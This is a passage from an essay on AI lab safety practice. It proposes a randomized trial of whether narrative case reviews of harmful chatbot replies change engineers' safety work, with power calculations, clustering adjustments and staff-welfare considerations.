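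The review also has to protect the people who take part. Distress and numbness among red-teamers are reasons to warn staff about the material, let them skip a case without explaining, and rotate those who prepare the files. *Storytelling at board meetings* (2023) warns that stories can harm tellers as well as listeners, and recommends time to prepare and reflect. If relatives come to speak, the chair should brief the staff first, because questions that sound defensive can feel like an interrogation to them.

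### A trial that a lab could run

To learn whether the stories make a difference, a lab could randomly assign half its product teams to case reviews and half to reviews of matched statistics, rather than adopting case reviews everywhere at once. Both groups would meet equally often, discuss the same problems, and assign owners and deadlines. Both would also see the replies that went wrong, but only the case-review teams would learn about the person who received them. If only the case-review teams saw the replies, they might fix more problems simply because they had better information about the fault. Any case in which a user seemed to be in immediate danger would go straight to the staff who handle emergencies, whichever group was due to see it.

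The lab could measure how many hours each engineer spends on safety, how many fixes each team ships and how many launches it delays. Counts alone can mislead, since a team can split one fix into five. Reviewers who don't know which group a team was in should also check whether each fix works and whether each delay was for a real problem. The trial could follow teams for six months or more, much longer than the sticky-stories trial did.

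The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect, which researchers often express as Cohen's d. If engineers' weekly hours on safety typically vary by two (the standard deviation), one extra hour is a medium effect, d = 0.5. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. For d = 0.5, that is 15.68 ÷ 0.25, or about 63.

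This assumes each person's result is independent, but teammates share a manager and a deadline. If a team has m members whose results correlate at ρ, the lab must multiply the number of people it needs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With eight people to a team and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7.

| Effect | People per group if independent | People per group after the adjustment | Teams of eight per group |
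|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (d = 0.5) | 63 | 107 | 14 |
| Small (d = 0.2) | 392 | 666 | 84 |

A large lab could probably find 28 teams. Detecting a small effect would take 168 teams, or 1,344 people, which might require several labs to cooperate. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, detecting even a medium effect would take 25 teams per group.

These numbers apply to outcomes that the lab can measure for each person, such as hours. Fixes usually belong to a whole team, so the lab gets only one count per team. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in those counts would take about 63 teams per group. The lab could roughly halve the number of teams by adjusting for how many fixes each team shipped before the trial, if the earlier and later counts correlated at about 0.7.

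Launch delays would be even harder to study. If case reviews doubled the share of launches that teams delayed, from 10% to 20%, the trial would need about 196 launches per group to detect the change. Few labs release that many substantial products in a year. The lab could also count formal requests for a delay, which should be more common than delays, and record who turned them down. This would help show whether case reviews fail to persuade teams or persuade them but don't change their managers' decisions.

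People in the two groups will also talk to each other. If enough stories spread between the groups to cut a medium effect by a third, the number of independent people needed would rise from 63 to about 141 per group. The lab could reduce this spread by assigning whole departments to one group or the other, but it would then have fewer units to compare.

Outside researchers should publish the trial's plan in advance and its results whatever they are, because a lab would be tempted to announce only a success. Finding no clear difference would be useful if the trial were large enough to rule out a worthwhile effect. The lab could then keep the owners, deadlines and statistics, and stop asking its staff to read distressing accounts of harm to individual people.
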